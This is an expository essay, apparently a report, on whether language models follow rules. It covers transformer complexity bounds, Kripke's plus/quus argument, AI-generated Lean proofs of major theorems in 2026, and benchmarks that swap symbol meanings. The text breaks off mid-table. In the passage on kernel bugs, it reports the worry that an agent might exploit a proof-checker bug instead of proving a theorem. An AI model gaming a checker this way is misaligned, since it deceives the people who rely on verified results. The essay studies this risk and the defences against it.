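Half of the proof is straightforward. A computer can simulate each pass through the network in polynomial time, so polynomially many passes stay within P. The other half constructs a transformer that imitates a Turing machine, an idealised computer that moves along a tape reading and writing symbols. The transformer writes one token per step of the machine, recording the machine's move and the symbol it wrote. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up the past moves to get that position,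 finds the last time the machine was there, and looks up the symbol written then.

Finding that earlier visit is difficult because attention produces averages instead of totals, so position 3 comes out as 3/10 after ten steps and as 3/20 after twenty. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by pairing 3/10 with 1/10 and 3/20 with 1/20. Both pairs are multiples of (3, 1), so rescaling them to the same length makes them identical, and attention can match them.

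Short chains of thought add much less. Merrill and Sabharwal could not name any concrete problem where it would help to take a logarithmic number of steps, which is about ten for an input of 1,000 tokens.

| Steps written for an input of length n | What the network can solve | Example of a limit, and the assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | It cannot compose arbitrarily long lists of permutations, if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |
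| About log n | Only problems that need logarithmic memory (the class L) | It cannot always tell whether a route exists through one-way streets, if L ≠ NL |
| About n | Any task that needs a fixed number of states, including the five cups | It cannot handle every context-free grammar, unless parsing takes only about n² time |
| A fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P | It cannot solve the hardest problems in NP, if P ≠ NP |

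These results describe idealised networks. The constructions that give transformers extra power use a simplified form of attention and a slightly altered way of rescaling numbers between layers. More recent work in Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey shows that the standard form of attention can also simulate any Turing machine, if the chain of thought has no length limit. In practice, a chain of n³ tokens would require far too much computation for most inputs.

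### How secure the assumptions are

Transformers without a chain of thought provably stay within TC⁰, but most claims about which problems lie outside TC⁰ are conjectures. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that nobody has even ruled out that TC⁰ equals P. If the two were equal, a fixed number of layers would be much less of a restriction than it seems. Anthropic's proof in November 2026 that VP ≠ VNP, a statement about computing polynomials, does not settle this. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a blog post by Lance Fortnow, explains that the proof gives no technique for separating the traditional classes.

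Other limits in computer science rest on the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH), which concerns problems that ask whether some choice of true and false for n variables makes a formula true. Trying every choice takes up to 2ⁿ attempts, and SETH states roughly that no method is substantially faster for all such formulas. SETH implies a weaker hypothesis, ETH. An OpenAI model refuted ETH in October 2026, so SETH is also false.

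None of the limits in the table assumed ETH or SETH. They depend on differences between complexity classes, or in one case on how fast a computer can parse, and the refutation settles neither. A limit that did assume SETH would have lost its support but might still be true. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) makes this point about the many hardness results derived from the two hypotheses. The practical effect is also small. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that on any input that fits in a computer's memory, the new algorithm just tries every possibility. Even so, researchers had relied on ETH since 1999, so its refutation is a reason to be a little less confident in TC⁰ ≠ NC¹.

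### What a network can express and what it learns

A proof that a transformer can apply a rule shows that some setting of its weights would work, but training may not find that setting. Counting, for example, needs only one attention step. To count the letter "a" in "banana", a network can represent each "a" as 1 and every other letter as 0, then average over the word. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the six letters in the word gives three. A transformer can therefore count exactly without a chain of thought, as long as it computes with enough numerical precision for the length of the input.

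Language models nonetheless miscount in some experiments, and TC⁰ can't be the reason. One possible cause is that models receive tokens instead of letters, so the input may never spell out "banana". Another is training to predict the next token, which rewards completing familiar patterns. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys research that attributes failures of memory and attention partly to this training. Experiments would need to test whether it also explains miscounting.

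Addition raises the same problem. Adding two numbers digit by digit is well within TC⁰, however long they are. Yet Barman and colleagues found that models trained on numbers up to a certain length had nearly perfect accuracy within that range, but their accuracy collapsed beyond it. They examined six remedies from earlier research. Many improved accuracy on longer numbers, some by a lot, but it still collapsed once the numbers were long enough.

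Barman and colleagues infer from the sudden collapse that the models had not learned the rule, since a system that had learned it should get worse gradually as the demands on its memory grew. This is plausible but not conclusive, because how well models add longer numbers also depends on how they represent each digit's position. A model might have learned to carry and still lose track of which digits to add. It is similarly unclear why networks fail on other problems in TC⁰. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* suggests that they may be unable to express a solution, because transformers can probably solve only some of the problems in TC⁰, or that they can express one but have trouble learning it.

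### Plus and quus

A model that adds perfectly up to 20 digits and fails at 21 is following some rule other than addition, but its answers to shorter sums would not have revealed this. Kripke's argument about "quus" is an extreme version of the same problem. Suppose Maria, who has never added a number as large as 57, answers 125 when asked for 68 plus 57. Kripke's sceptic argues as follows.

1. Maria has worked out only finitely many sums.
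2. They all fit addition. They also all fit quus, which differs from it only in giving 5 once either number reaches 57.
3. If Maria meant addition by "plus", some fact about her must make this so, and that fact must determine that 125 is the answer she ought to give.
4. No fact about her does this.
5. So there is no fact that Maria meant addition and not quus.

The second premise could list infinitely many rules, since moving the threshold to 58, 59 or any higher number gives another rule that fits. Most of the dispute is over the fourth premise. Maria might say that she learned to add by putting two heaps of stones together and counting them. The sceptic then asks how she knows that by "count" she meant counting, and not something that differs from it for heaps of 57 or more. *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026) traces this challenge to Wittgenstein, who argued that every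 interpretation of a rule is itself open to different interpretations. The problem is similar to that of Ryle's pupil, who accepted premise after premise without seeing that the conclusion followed.

### Replies to the sceptic

According to the dispositional reply, what Maria meant depends on how she would answer, even for sums nobody has asked her. If she would answer 125, she meant addition. The reply seems to suit language models especially well, because a model's internal numbers determine a probability for every possible next token after any text that fits in its input. Its dispositions are therefore definite even for questions it has never received.

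Kripke objected that dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that Maria would die before she finished reading them, and a model can take in only a limited amount of text. Their dispositions therefore fit infinitely many rules that differ only beyond those limits, just as Maria's past sums fit infinitely many rules.

People also have dispositions to make mistakes. If Maria regularly forgets to carry, a simple version of the reply implies that she never makes an error, because she means whatever rule gives the answers she is disposed to give. By the same reasoning, Qwen3-32B would have made no errors in Barman and colleagues' addition test, because it perfectly computed some unfamiliar function. Calling its wrong sums errors requires a standard for what the model should have said, and facts about what it would say don't provide one.

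A defender can appeal to ideal conditions, such as unlimited memory and no distractions, but then has to describe those conditions without defining them as the ones in which Maria adds correctly.

Another response is that addition is simpler than quus, so a sensible learner will prefer it. Developers can build such preferences into a network, but Barman and colleagues point out that programming a procedure into a transformer doesn't show that it can learn new ones. They also reject an appeal to "learning in the limit", a theory of learners that eventually settle on the right rule as examples keep arriving. In general, neither such a learner nor anyone who has seen only the examples so far can determine when it has settled.

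Kripke himself argued that correctness depends on a community. On his view, Maria's answer is right because other people who add would accept it, and would correct her if she said 5. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) concludes that a machine can match the patterns of arithmetic without following its rules, because following a rule means taking part in a practice in which others can evaluate and correct one's actions. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) similarly treats rules as descriptions of regularities in behaviour, rather than as the causes of those regularities.

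The community view explains why 125 is the right answer, but it is less useful for judging whether a system is dependable. A pocket calculator adds well without taking part in any practice. Barman and colleagues accept that a community's practice settles which answers are correct, but say it doesn't identify the ability that produces those answers.

### What tests can establish

The difficulty for testers comes from the first two premises alone, which hardly anyone disputes, so testers don't have to settle whether facts about meaning exist. A new case can still eliminate some of the rival rules. If Maria answers 125, she is not following the version of quus with a threshold of 57. If she then adds two 30-digit numbers correctly, that rules out every version with a threshold below those numbers. Infinitely many rival rules remain, but most are not serious candidates, because nothing in Maria's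 education would have led her to them.

A language model may appear to have learned addition when it has only memorised common sums, or learned a method that works only for numbers of familiar length. To rule out these more ordinary explanations, some experimenters alter a familiar rule or make its inputs much longer. Small changes may not be enough. Barman and colleagues warn that some benchmarks described as testing unfamiliar problems may be close to the training data, and they cite experiments in which small transformers coped with slight changes in their inputs but failed sharply on larger changes.

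Theory sometimes shows that a model cannot have learned the intended rule. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, a transformer that composes permutations without a chain of thought must give a wrong answer for some list of permutations, even if it has passed every test so far. The theory doesn't identify that list, so finding where the model fails still takes experiments.

Tests can also support a claim about reliability without identifying the rule. Suppose an airline tests an agent on 300 randomly chosen real customer requests, and the agent handles all of them correctly. If the agent failed on 1% or more of such requests, the chance of this result would be under 5%. The airline then has good evidence that the failure rate is below 1%, whatever rule the agent is using, but only for requests of the same kind. If the airline introduces a new type of ticket next month, the 300 successes may be little evidence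 of how the agent will handle it.

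## Results in mathematics, science and programming

An agent that has handled 300 airline requests correctly may still mishandle a new kind of request. Mathematics avoids this problem because a proof assistant can check every new proof, so nobody needs to know which rule the model followed. In the second half of 2026, AI systems produced checked proofs that settled some of the best-known open problems in mathematics. These proofs are the strongest evidence so far that language models can reason formally, but they are weaker evidence that models do so reliably, because a proof assistant filters out failed attempts.

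### The theorems of 2026

In September, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model had found that a solution to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down. Quanta Magazine reports that this resolved one of the six Millennium Prize Problems still open, each worth $1 million, and that Lean has checked the proof. A month later, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), solve 372 major open problems.

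On 26 October, OpenAI and Anthropic separately announced refutations of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which concerns a kind of puzzle called 3-SAT. Suppose a host is choosing whom to invite to dinner, under conditions such as "Anna comes, or Ben comes, or Carla stays away". Each condition has three parts, at least one of which must hold, and the puzzle is whether any guest list meets all the conditions. ETH states that, for some positive number c, every method needs at least about 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case when there are n possible guests.

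OpenAI's method beats the ETH bound for every c. According to Computational Complexity, its exponent is roughly n × log log n / √(log n), whereas ETH requires at least c × n. The fraction multiplying n shrinks towards zero, so it eventually falls below any c, but it shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, and leaving out the constant, it is about 0.66 when n is 2¹⁰⁰ and about 0.13 when n is 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. The method in Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which an internal Claude model discovered, also counts solutions. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within two days, so at least some people understood the central idea almost at once.

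OpenAI also released a proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory that day. The theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, and physicists had used it for decades without a proof that it makes mathematical sense in four dimensions. The AI's computer-checked proof shows that it does. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. Douglas, Gross and colleagues criticised it in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) for not properly crediting the earlier human work it rests on. The proof solves half of another Millennium Prize problem, but the other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November.

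Then, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that, under the hypothesis, all the function's zeros, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line in the complex plane. This implies that the error in the standard estimate of how many primes lie below a given number grows roughly like the square root of that number. Below a million, for example, the estimate is 78,628 primes and the true number is 78,498.

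*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. It found that mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when no more than four were resolved in any one year.

### From a statement to an accepted proof

The Riemann proof was 17 million lines of Lean code with no accompanying paper. Nobody had read it all, but the maintainers of Lean and its library certified it the next day. They could do this because Lean checks each inference in a proof.

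In Lean, a proof of "if p then q" is a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q. Modus ponens is applying this function to a proof of p. Someone who tries to affirm the consequent has a proof of q instead, which Lean rejects because the function takes only proofs of p. A long proof consists of many such steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each one.

Lean's kernel checks only whether the code proves the statement written in it. Eight days before Alpöge's release, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who formalises proofs, set out four questions for judging AI-written Lean in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. The Lean and Mathlib communities answer them one by one in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

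| Question | Answer for the Riemann proof |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean? | Yes. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, and experts had vetted it. |
| Does the code compile? | Yes. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof. |
| Does it prove that statement and not a similar one? | Yes. Two independent programs compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement and found them identical. |
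| Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in Lean? | It is valid. The official kernel and several independent checkers accepted it. |

Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis is that if the zeta function is zero at a number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of the trivial zeros (−2, −4, −6 and so on), then the real part of s is ½. The statement excludes 1 because the zeta function is undefined there, but a function in Lean must return a value for every input. People wrote and checked the statement before the proof existed, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could make the problem easier by changing the wording.

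In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Michael Rubinstein describes a separate check he ran with Claude Code on computers at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled. The theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. This matters because code still compiles if its author declares a new axiom that assumes the hard part. A second kernel, written by different programmers, then checked the 1,484,729 definitions and lemmas on which the theorems rest and found no errors.

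Using several kernels guards against bugs, which people had some reason to worry about in 2026. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that AI models had become very good at finding errors in proof checkers, and that Lean's kernel and others saw a short spike of such errors. Some people feared that an agent with a hard theorem to prove might look for a bug in the checker instead. Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless someone explicitly asked it to. He nonetheless built con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it can never accept a false proof, assuming that ordinary set theory is consistent. Con-leche was among the programs that accepted the Riemann proof.

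The model supplied the definitions, lemmas and steps under Alpöge's guidance, and the kernels enforced the rules of inference. People judged whether the statement was the right one and whether to trust the programs. Understanding the proof was a separate task that took longer. Rubinstein's guide for human readers is 265 pages long and depends on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Six kernels accepted it.

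A rival proof by the mathematician Alessandro Masullo, a 940-page draft in ordinary mathematical prose, appeared on the day of Alpöge's release. Readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Experts could follow Masullo's argument but not yet rely on it. With the AI's argument, the usual order was reversed, because experts could rely on it before they could follow it.

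### Whether the formal statement says what it should

The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case for the first of Buzzard's questions, because its statement is short and Mathlib already contained it. Buzzard uses Fermat's Last Theorem to show how easily a formal statement can go wrong. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The obvious two-line Lean version uses "natural numbers" instead of positive ones, and Lean's natural numbers include zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the formal statement is false. Lean still compiles it, because a false statement can be well formed.

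A mistake that makes a formal statement false does no lasting damage, because nobody will ever prove the statement. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. The classification of finite simple groups, whose proof is one of the longest in mathematics, is the theorem that every group of a certain basic type appears on a known list. The company Axiom announced an AI-generated proof of it in Lean. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the most intricate definitions carefully, and he considered the proof's existence the best evidence that the statement was right.

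That evidence counts only against errors in the definitions that removed a group from the list. Such an error would have made the theorem false, and the proof would probably have failed. An error that added groups that don't belong would have left the theorem true and made it easier to prove. If the list accidentally included every group, for example, the theorem would be trivial, and Lean would still accept the proof.

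Sometimes the formal statement openly covers less than the paper. Of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. A reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily be misled, though OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more.

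The ETH refutation has a similar gap, though a harmless one. OpenAI's Lean proof gives a slightly weaker bound than its paper. Szeider checked the formal statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, with a bound that still grows too slowly for ETH to be true. In Anthropic's case the comparison was less independent. AI models compared the Lean proof with the printed one, according to the company's paper, quoted in Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). That comparison affects how confident readers can be that the printed argument matches the Lean proof, but not whether the Lean proof passes the kernel's check.

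In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) write that AI has become "remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally", but warn that a rush to formalise everything is more likely to do lasting damage than to help. Errors in a library of definitions that nobody has checked could spread to every theorem that relies on it.

### Physics calculations and long software tasks

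Most scientific work has no formal proof checker to verify it. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 research calculations in theoretical physics. Each had a definite answer that nobody had published, and a typical one would take a world expert up to about a day. The model got 49 final answers right, at an average cost of under $3 per calculation.

Graders initially marked several of the model's answers wrong, but the mistakes were in the human solutions, and the model found them. Without those corrections, the score would have understated the model's ability. Scores on older tests whose answer keys nobody has rechecked may also be too low.

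The score covers every problem in a fixed set, so it is better evidence of reliability than a list of successes. With only 50 problems, though, one failure is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from well under 1% to about 11%. The score also covers only final answers, so, like Barman and colleagues' addition test, it can't show how the model reached them. This may not matter much in research physics, since a physicist usually wants the answer and accepts any sound method of getting it.

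The time horizon, a common measure of AI performance on software tasks, comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reports that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on its mostly software tasks. In March 2025 it was about an hour. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

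METR defines the time horizon at a 50% success rate, so a model with a horizon of 27 hours fails half of its attempts at 27-hour tasks. Because this rate is an average, it could describe a model that always completes the same half of the tasks or one that completes each task on half of its attempts. Only the first model would be dependable, and only for someone who could tell which tasks it would complete.

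Programmers usually check software by running it on a list of test cases, which can miss errors on other inputs. Con-leche has an accompanying proof that covers every input, but this is possible only because somebody could state exactly what the program must never do. An earlier design that Breitner developed with Claude justified each of its steps in set theory as it ran. It could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but it was too slow for practical use and he abandoned it. A proof of correctness would not have revealed that it was too slow.

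### From solved problems to dependable reasoning

A system's ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis doesn't show that it follows simple rules reliably. Companies announce the problems their models solve and rarely list the ones their models failed to solve. OpenAI's October release is a partial exception, because *Open No More* reports that the AI solved under 10% of the problems it received. If the 372 solved problems are less than a tenth of the total, the AI received more than 3,700, and over 3,300 of them produced no public manuscript.

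These were open problems, and few mathematicians would come near a 10% success rate on them. That rate is not directly comparable with the 98% in *TheoPhysEval*, since each depends heavily on how the problems were chosen. Neither measures how often a model makes bad inferences, because a model can fail either by finding no proof or by presenting a wrong proof as correct. The second kind of failure is much worse for someone who relies on the system. Three of OpenAI's papers, none of which came with Lean code, failed in this way and have since been retracted over a sign error.

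The contrast between papers with and without Lean code points to a more basic problem with the inference, which is that a checker can make a system reliable even if the model often writes invalid proofs. This is why pass@k suits this kind of work. If a model writes a valid proof in only 1 of 100 attempts on average, the chance of at least one valid proof in 500 attempts is still more than 99%, and the checker identifies it.

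The arrangement works only if the checker is far more reliable than the model. The table shows what happens with the same model if the checker sometimes accepts an invalid proof.

| Chance of accepting an invalid proof | Share of accepted proofs that are invalid |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 0.01% |

A human referee who misses one bad proof in 100 would be reliable enough for careful colleagues, who submit few bad proofs. The same referee would accept about as many bad proofs as good ones from this model. This is partly why the spike in kernel bugs alarmed people, and why the Riemann proof was checked with so many kernels.

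### Whether search alone could find the proofs

One reply is that filtering can't explain the results, because a filter can't select a valid proof unless somebody proposes one. Blind search has no realistic chance of producing one. Even if each line of the short Riemann proof offered only two choices, there would be 2⁷⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible proofs, and all the world's computers could try only a negligible share of them.

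A prover can do much better than blind search by checking as it goes, although this reply is right about blind search itself. Suppose a proof has 1,000 lemmas and a model proves each lemma on one attempt in 100. If the model had to write the whole proof before checking any of it, it would succeed once in 100¹⁰⁰⁰ attempts. If Lean checks each lemma separately, the model needs about 100 attempts per lemma, or 100,000 in total. OpenAI's agents had room for a lot of trial and error. The Next Web reports that about 10,000 of them worked on the Navier–Stokes problem over 88 hours, or roughly a century of running time if all of them ran throughout.

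Lean can check that a lemma is true, but not that it is useful, and it can't supply the list of 1,000 lemmas. A model could keep proving true but useless lemmas forever, so someone or something has to work out which lemmas lead to the theorem, and in what order. The proofs are therefore good evidence that the models can plan a long argument and judge which ideas are promising, but much weaker evidence that any single step is likely to be right the first time.

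In the Riemann case, humans did some of the planning. Torres summarises a Quanta Magazine comparison of Alpöge's months of expert guidance with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. The October results are better evidence of what a model can do alone, because the Riemann proof reflects what a model and an expert can do together.

Generations of mathematicians had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so it fits badly with the suspicion that AI companies were searching the literature for easy problems that only looked hard. Scientific American had suggested this before the proof, when it was a reasonable suspicion. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, pointed out there that a reputation for difficulty can keep experts away from a problem, so that an easy solution goes unnoticed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge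 Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, adds that people had named this problem in advance, more often than any other, as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. This rules out the objection that the company picked it afterwards because it happened to be easy.

The count by djbinder gives broader support because it ranks problems by how often papers mention them, not by whether AI has solved them. It also shows no sign that AI relies on finding counterexamples, which might be the easiest results to reach by search. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. So the suspicion that AI solves only easy problems now looks mostly wrong. The count doesn't show how many attempts each solution took, or how the models did on the 68 problems in the top 100 that remained open.

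Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything that people can definitely test. If he is right, reliability will spread first to jobs where somebody can build a good checker. For example, a simple program between an airline's AI agent and its booking system could block every change to a basic-economy ticket. The program would not help a customer whom the agent wrongly refuses to help, because the agent would send no request to check.

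A model proving a theorem can also choose its method, because any valid proof will do. If it is bad at one method, it can try another. A booking agent has to apply the particular rule that covers the customer's request, and a model executing a program under altered rules likewise has to follow the rules it is given.

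## Experiments that change the content or meaning of a rule

Experimenters can test whether a model follows a rule by keeping the logical form of a problem and changing something else, such as the names and numbers, the subject, or the meaning of the symbols. A model that applies the rule should do about as well on the new version, while one that relies on what such problems usually look like will probably do worse.

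A lower score on the new version doesn't prove that the model has no rule. The students in Evans's study were less likely to accept an argument when its conclusion was hard to believe, yet validity still affected their answers.

### New names and numbers

In 2023 Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues found that language models were less accurate on familiar tasks when the conventions were unfamiliar, such as addition in base 9, where 27 + 62 is 100. A year later researchers at Apple published GSM-Symbolic, which turns 100 school word problems into templates with replaceable names and numbers. Models often do worse on the new versions than on the originals. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) takes this as a sign that the models had partly memorised the originals.

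Somewhat newer models are harder to distract. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) altered the same 100 problems in thousands of ways. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 98% of the originals and scored at least 96% when the problems contained paraphrases, misspellings, odd formatting or irrelevant sentences. Gemini 2.5 Flash also held up well, but GPT-4o-mini fell from 89% to 68% when the problems included irrelevant sentences. But the altered problems kept the original numbers and answers, so a model that had memorised the answers could still pass.

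Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, changed only the numbers in a problem about a girl called Alice, who has N brothers and M sisters. The model has to work out how many sisters one of her brothers has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. The researchers tried four pairs of numbers, none above seven, and ran each pair 60 times on GPT-4. It averaged 48% correct, but was right almost every time with one pair and almost never with another.

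The models had the separate skills they needed. They did well with every pair of numbers when asked how many girls there are in total, which has the same answer. Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that the models failed to recognise that the four versions have the same structure.

The researchers also found signs of memorisation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out a month after the problem became public, solved it almost perfectly but failed on a similar problem that was not yet public. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern after they trained it on the published problem.

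Reasoning models did better, but the accuracy of most still varied a lot with the numbers in the problem. DeepSeek-R1 scored 97% on a set of competition problems and 59% on a version of the Alice problem about friends. The accuracy of OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini varied only slightly, though they may have seen similar problems in training.

The *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) tests more recent models by applying 13 transformations to problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. On average, accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 52% for Claude Opus 4.6. Some transformations scramble or encode the text, so a low score may reflect trouble reading the problem rather than trouble with the mathematics. All the models handled changes of wording fairly well, which suggests that wording is now a minor problem for the best models. Still, the result for Claude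 Opus 4.6 is a reason not to assume that every leading model is robust.

### Programs in which plus means minus

*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changes the rules themselves, unlike experiments that change only the names or numbers in an arithmetic problem. In its test, PLSemanticsBench, a model is given a short computer program and a complete set of rules for running it, and must say what the program does.

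The programs are written in a small version of the language C. Each rule is a conditional. For example, the rule for addition is that if v₃ is the sum of v₁ and v₂, then the expression "v₁ + v₂" becomes v₃. Running a program means finding the rule that fits the next step, applying it, and repeating until the program ends.

The test has three versions:

- In the ordinary version, the symbols have their usual meanings.
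- In the swapped version, familiar symbols exchange meanings. Plus means minus, times means divide, "greater than" means "less than", and the reverse.
- In the unfamiliar version, letters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which models have rarely seen, replace the usual symbols. Only the supplied rules give their meanings.

This short program shows the effect of swapping the symbols:

```
int n;
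n = 6;
if (n > 2) { n = (n + 2); } else { n = (n * 2); };
n = (n - 1);
```

| Step | Ordinary meanings | Swapped meanings |
|---|---|---|
| `n = 6` | n is 6 | n is 6 |
| `n > 2` | 6 is greater than 2, so take the first branch | 6 is not less than 2, so take the second branch |
| The branch | 6 + 2 = 8 | `n * 2` means 6 ÷ 2 = 3 |
| `n - 1` | 8 − 1 = 7 | 3 + 1 = 4 |

The right answer is 7 with the ordinary meanings and 4 with the swapped ones. A model that ignores the new rules will answer 7 both times. A model that applies the new arithmetic but keeps the ordinary meaning of ">" will get 5, and one that applies only the change to ">" will get 11. With unfamiliar symbols, the right answer is 7 again, because the program does the same thing as the ordinary version.

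Thimmaiah and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025. Before the main test, they checked whether the models could read the rules by asking them to match each rule to one of five English descriptions, and vice versa. Most models were almost perfect at this in all three versions, so when they later failed to run a program, it was probably not because they misunderstood the notation.

The table shows how often six of the models gave the correct final value of every variable in short, human-written programs. One column gives their scores when the prompt contained no rules.

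| Model | No rules supplied | Ordinary rules | Swapped symbols | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, told to work step by step | 75% | 77% | 2% | 48% |
| DS-Qwen 32B | 84% | 95% | 3% | 77% |
| QwQ-32B | 93% | 98% | 7% | 86% |
| o3-mini | 94% | 100% | 63% | 95% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 100% | 79% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% | 99% | 98% | 100% |

Thimmaiah and colleagues report in their summary that models reached accuracies of up to 90% under ordinary rules and lost as much as 40 to 60 percentage points when the symbols changed or the programs became more complex. In their detailed results, however, several models scored at or near 100% under ordinary rules, and DS-Qwen 32B, a reasoning model from DeepSeek, lost 92 points when the symbols swapped meanings.

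GPT-5-mini got every program right without seeing any rules, so its perfect score under ordinary rules doesn't show that it used them. The swapped version is a much better test, because relying on the usual meanings normally leads to a wrong answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 98% on that version is good evidence that it applied the supplied rules to short programs.

Working step by step did not help the four models without built-in reasoning apply the new meanings. It raised their accuracy under ordinary rules from 24–33% to 65–77%, but with swapped symbols they scored 4% or less, presumably because they were still running the programs with the ordinary meanings.

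### Swapped and unfamiliar symbols

DS-Qwen 32B scored 77% with unfamiliar symbols and 3% with swapped ones. Both versions require a model to use definitions from the prompt, but only the swapped one also requires it to override meanings it has already learned. The 77% score suggests that the model can use such definitions, so the learned meanings seem to have caused most of the difficulty.

That comparison may slightly overstate the model's ability to follow rules. If an unknown symbol appears between n and 1 in a loop that seems to be counting upwards, it probably means plus, and a model could guess this without reading the rules. A good score with unfamiliar symbols is therefore weaker evidence of rule-following than a good score with swapped ones.

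The way the rules were written also made a big difference. The table above is for rules that describe very small steps. Thimmaiah and colleagues also wrote the rules in K, a notation that describes larger steps. With swapped symbols, QwQ-32B scored 7% with the small-step rules and 71% with the K rules, although it scored 98% with both when the symbols had their ordinary meanings. QwQ-32B could evidently apply the swapped meanings in many cases when the rules were written in K.

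On longer programs, accuracy fell even when the new symbols had no familiar meanings to conflict with their definitions. On computer-generated programs, typically almost 800 lines long, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 69% with ordinary small-step rules, 39% with swapped symbols and 47% with unfamiliar ones. Unfamiliar symbols lowered the score by 22 points and swapped symbols by 30, so the old meanings of plus and minus can't be the main cause of the loss. Keeping many new definitions in use through a complicated program seems to be hard in itself.

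Thimmaiah and colleagues also asked models which rules apply to a piece of code while the variables keep the same values. They argue that models rely mainly on habit here too. The results for o3-mini with the K rules fit this claim, since swapping the symbols lowered its score from 93% to 65%. The results with the small-step rules fit it poorly, because no model lost more than nine points, although several had low scores to begin with.

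The hardest task was writing a full trace, which lists every rule the program uses and the values of the variables after each step. Only four of the 11 models produced any correct traces, even for the short programs. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score, 35% with altered symbols. It scored 32% with the ordinary small-step rules, so the change of meaning did not cause the low score.

A single mistake makes a trace wrong, and the typical trace had about 20 steps. A model that got each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others, would get all 20 right only 36% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro may therefore have been fairly accurate at each step. Still, its final values were nearly always right, while its traces were usually wrong. Qwen3-32B showed a similar pattern when Barman and colleagues had it add numbers by a written rule. Gemini may have reached some answers in another way, or used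 the right rules and made mistakes in listing them.

### Familiar subjects and believable conclusions

The selection task tests whether a rule's subject matters when its form stays the same. Abe and colleagues gave nine openly available models 80 problems with deontic rules, such as the one about nurses and gloves, and 80 with descriptive rules, which pair unrelated things such as odd numbers and capital letters. An answer counted only if the model chose both correct cards and no others. These are the results for seven of the models without worked examples:

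| Model | Deontic rules | Descriptive rules |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 70% |
| Qwen3-32B | 98.8% | 60% |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.5% | 52.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.5% | 38.8% |
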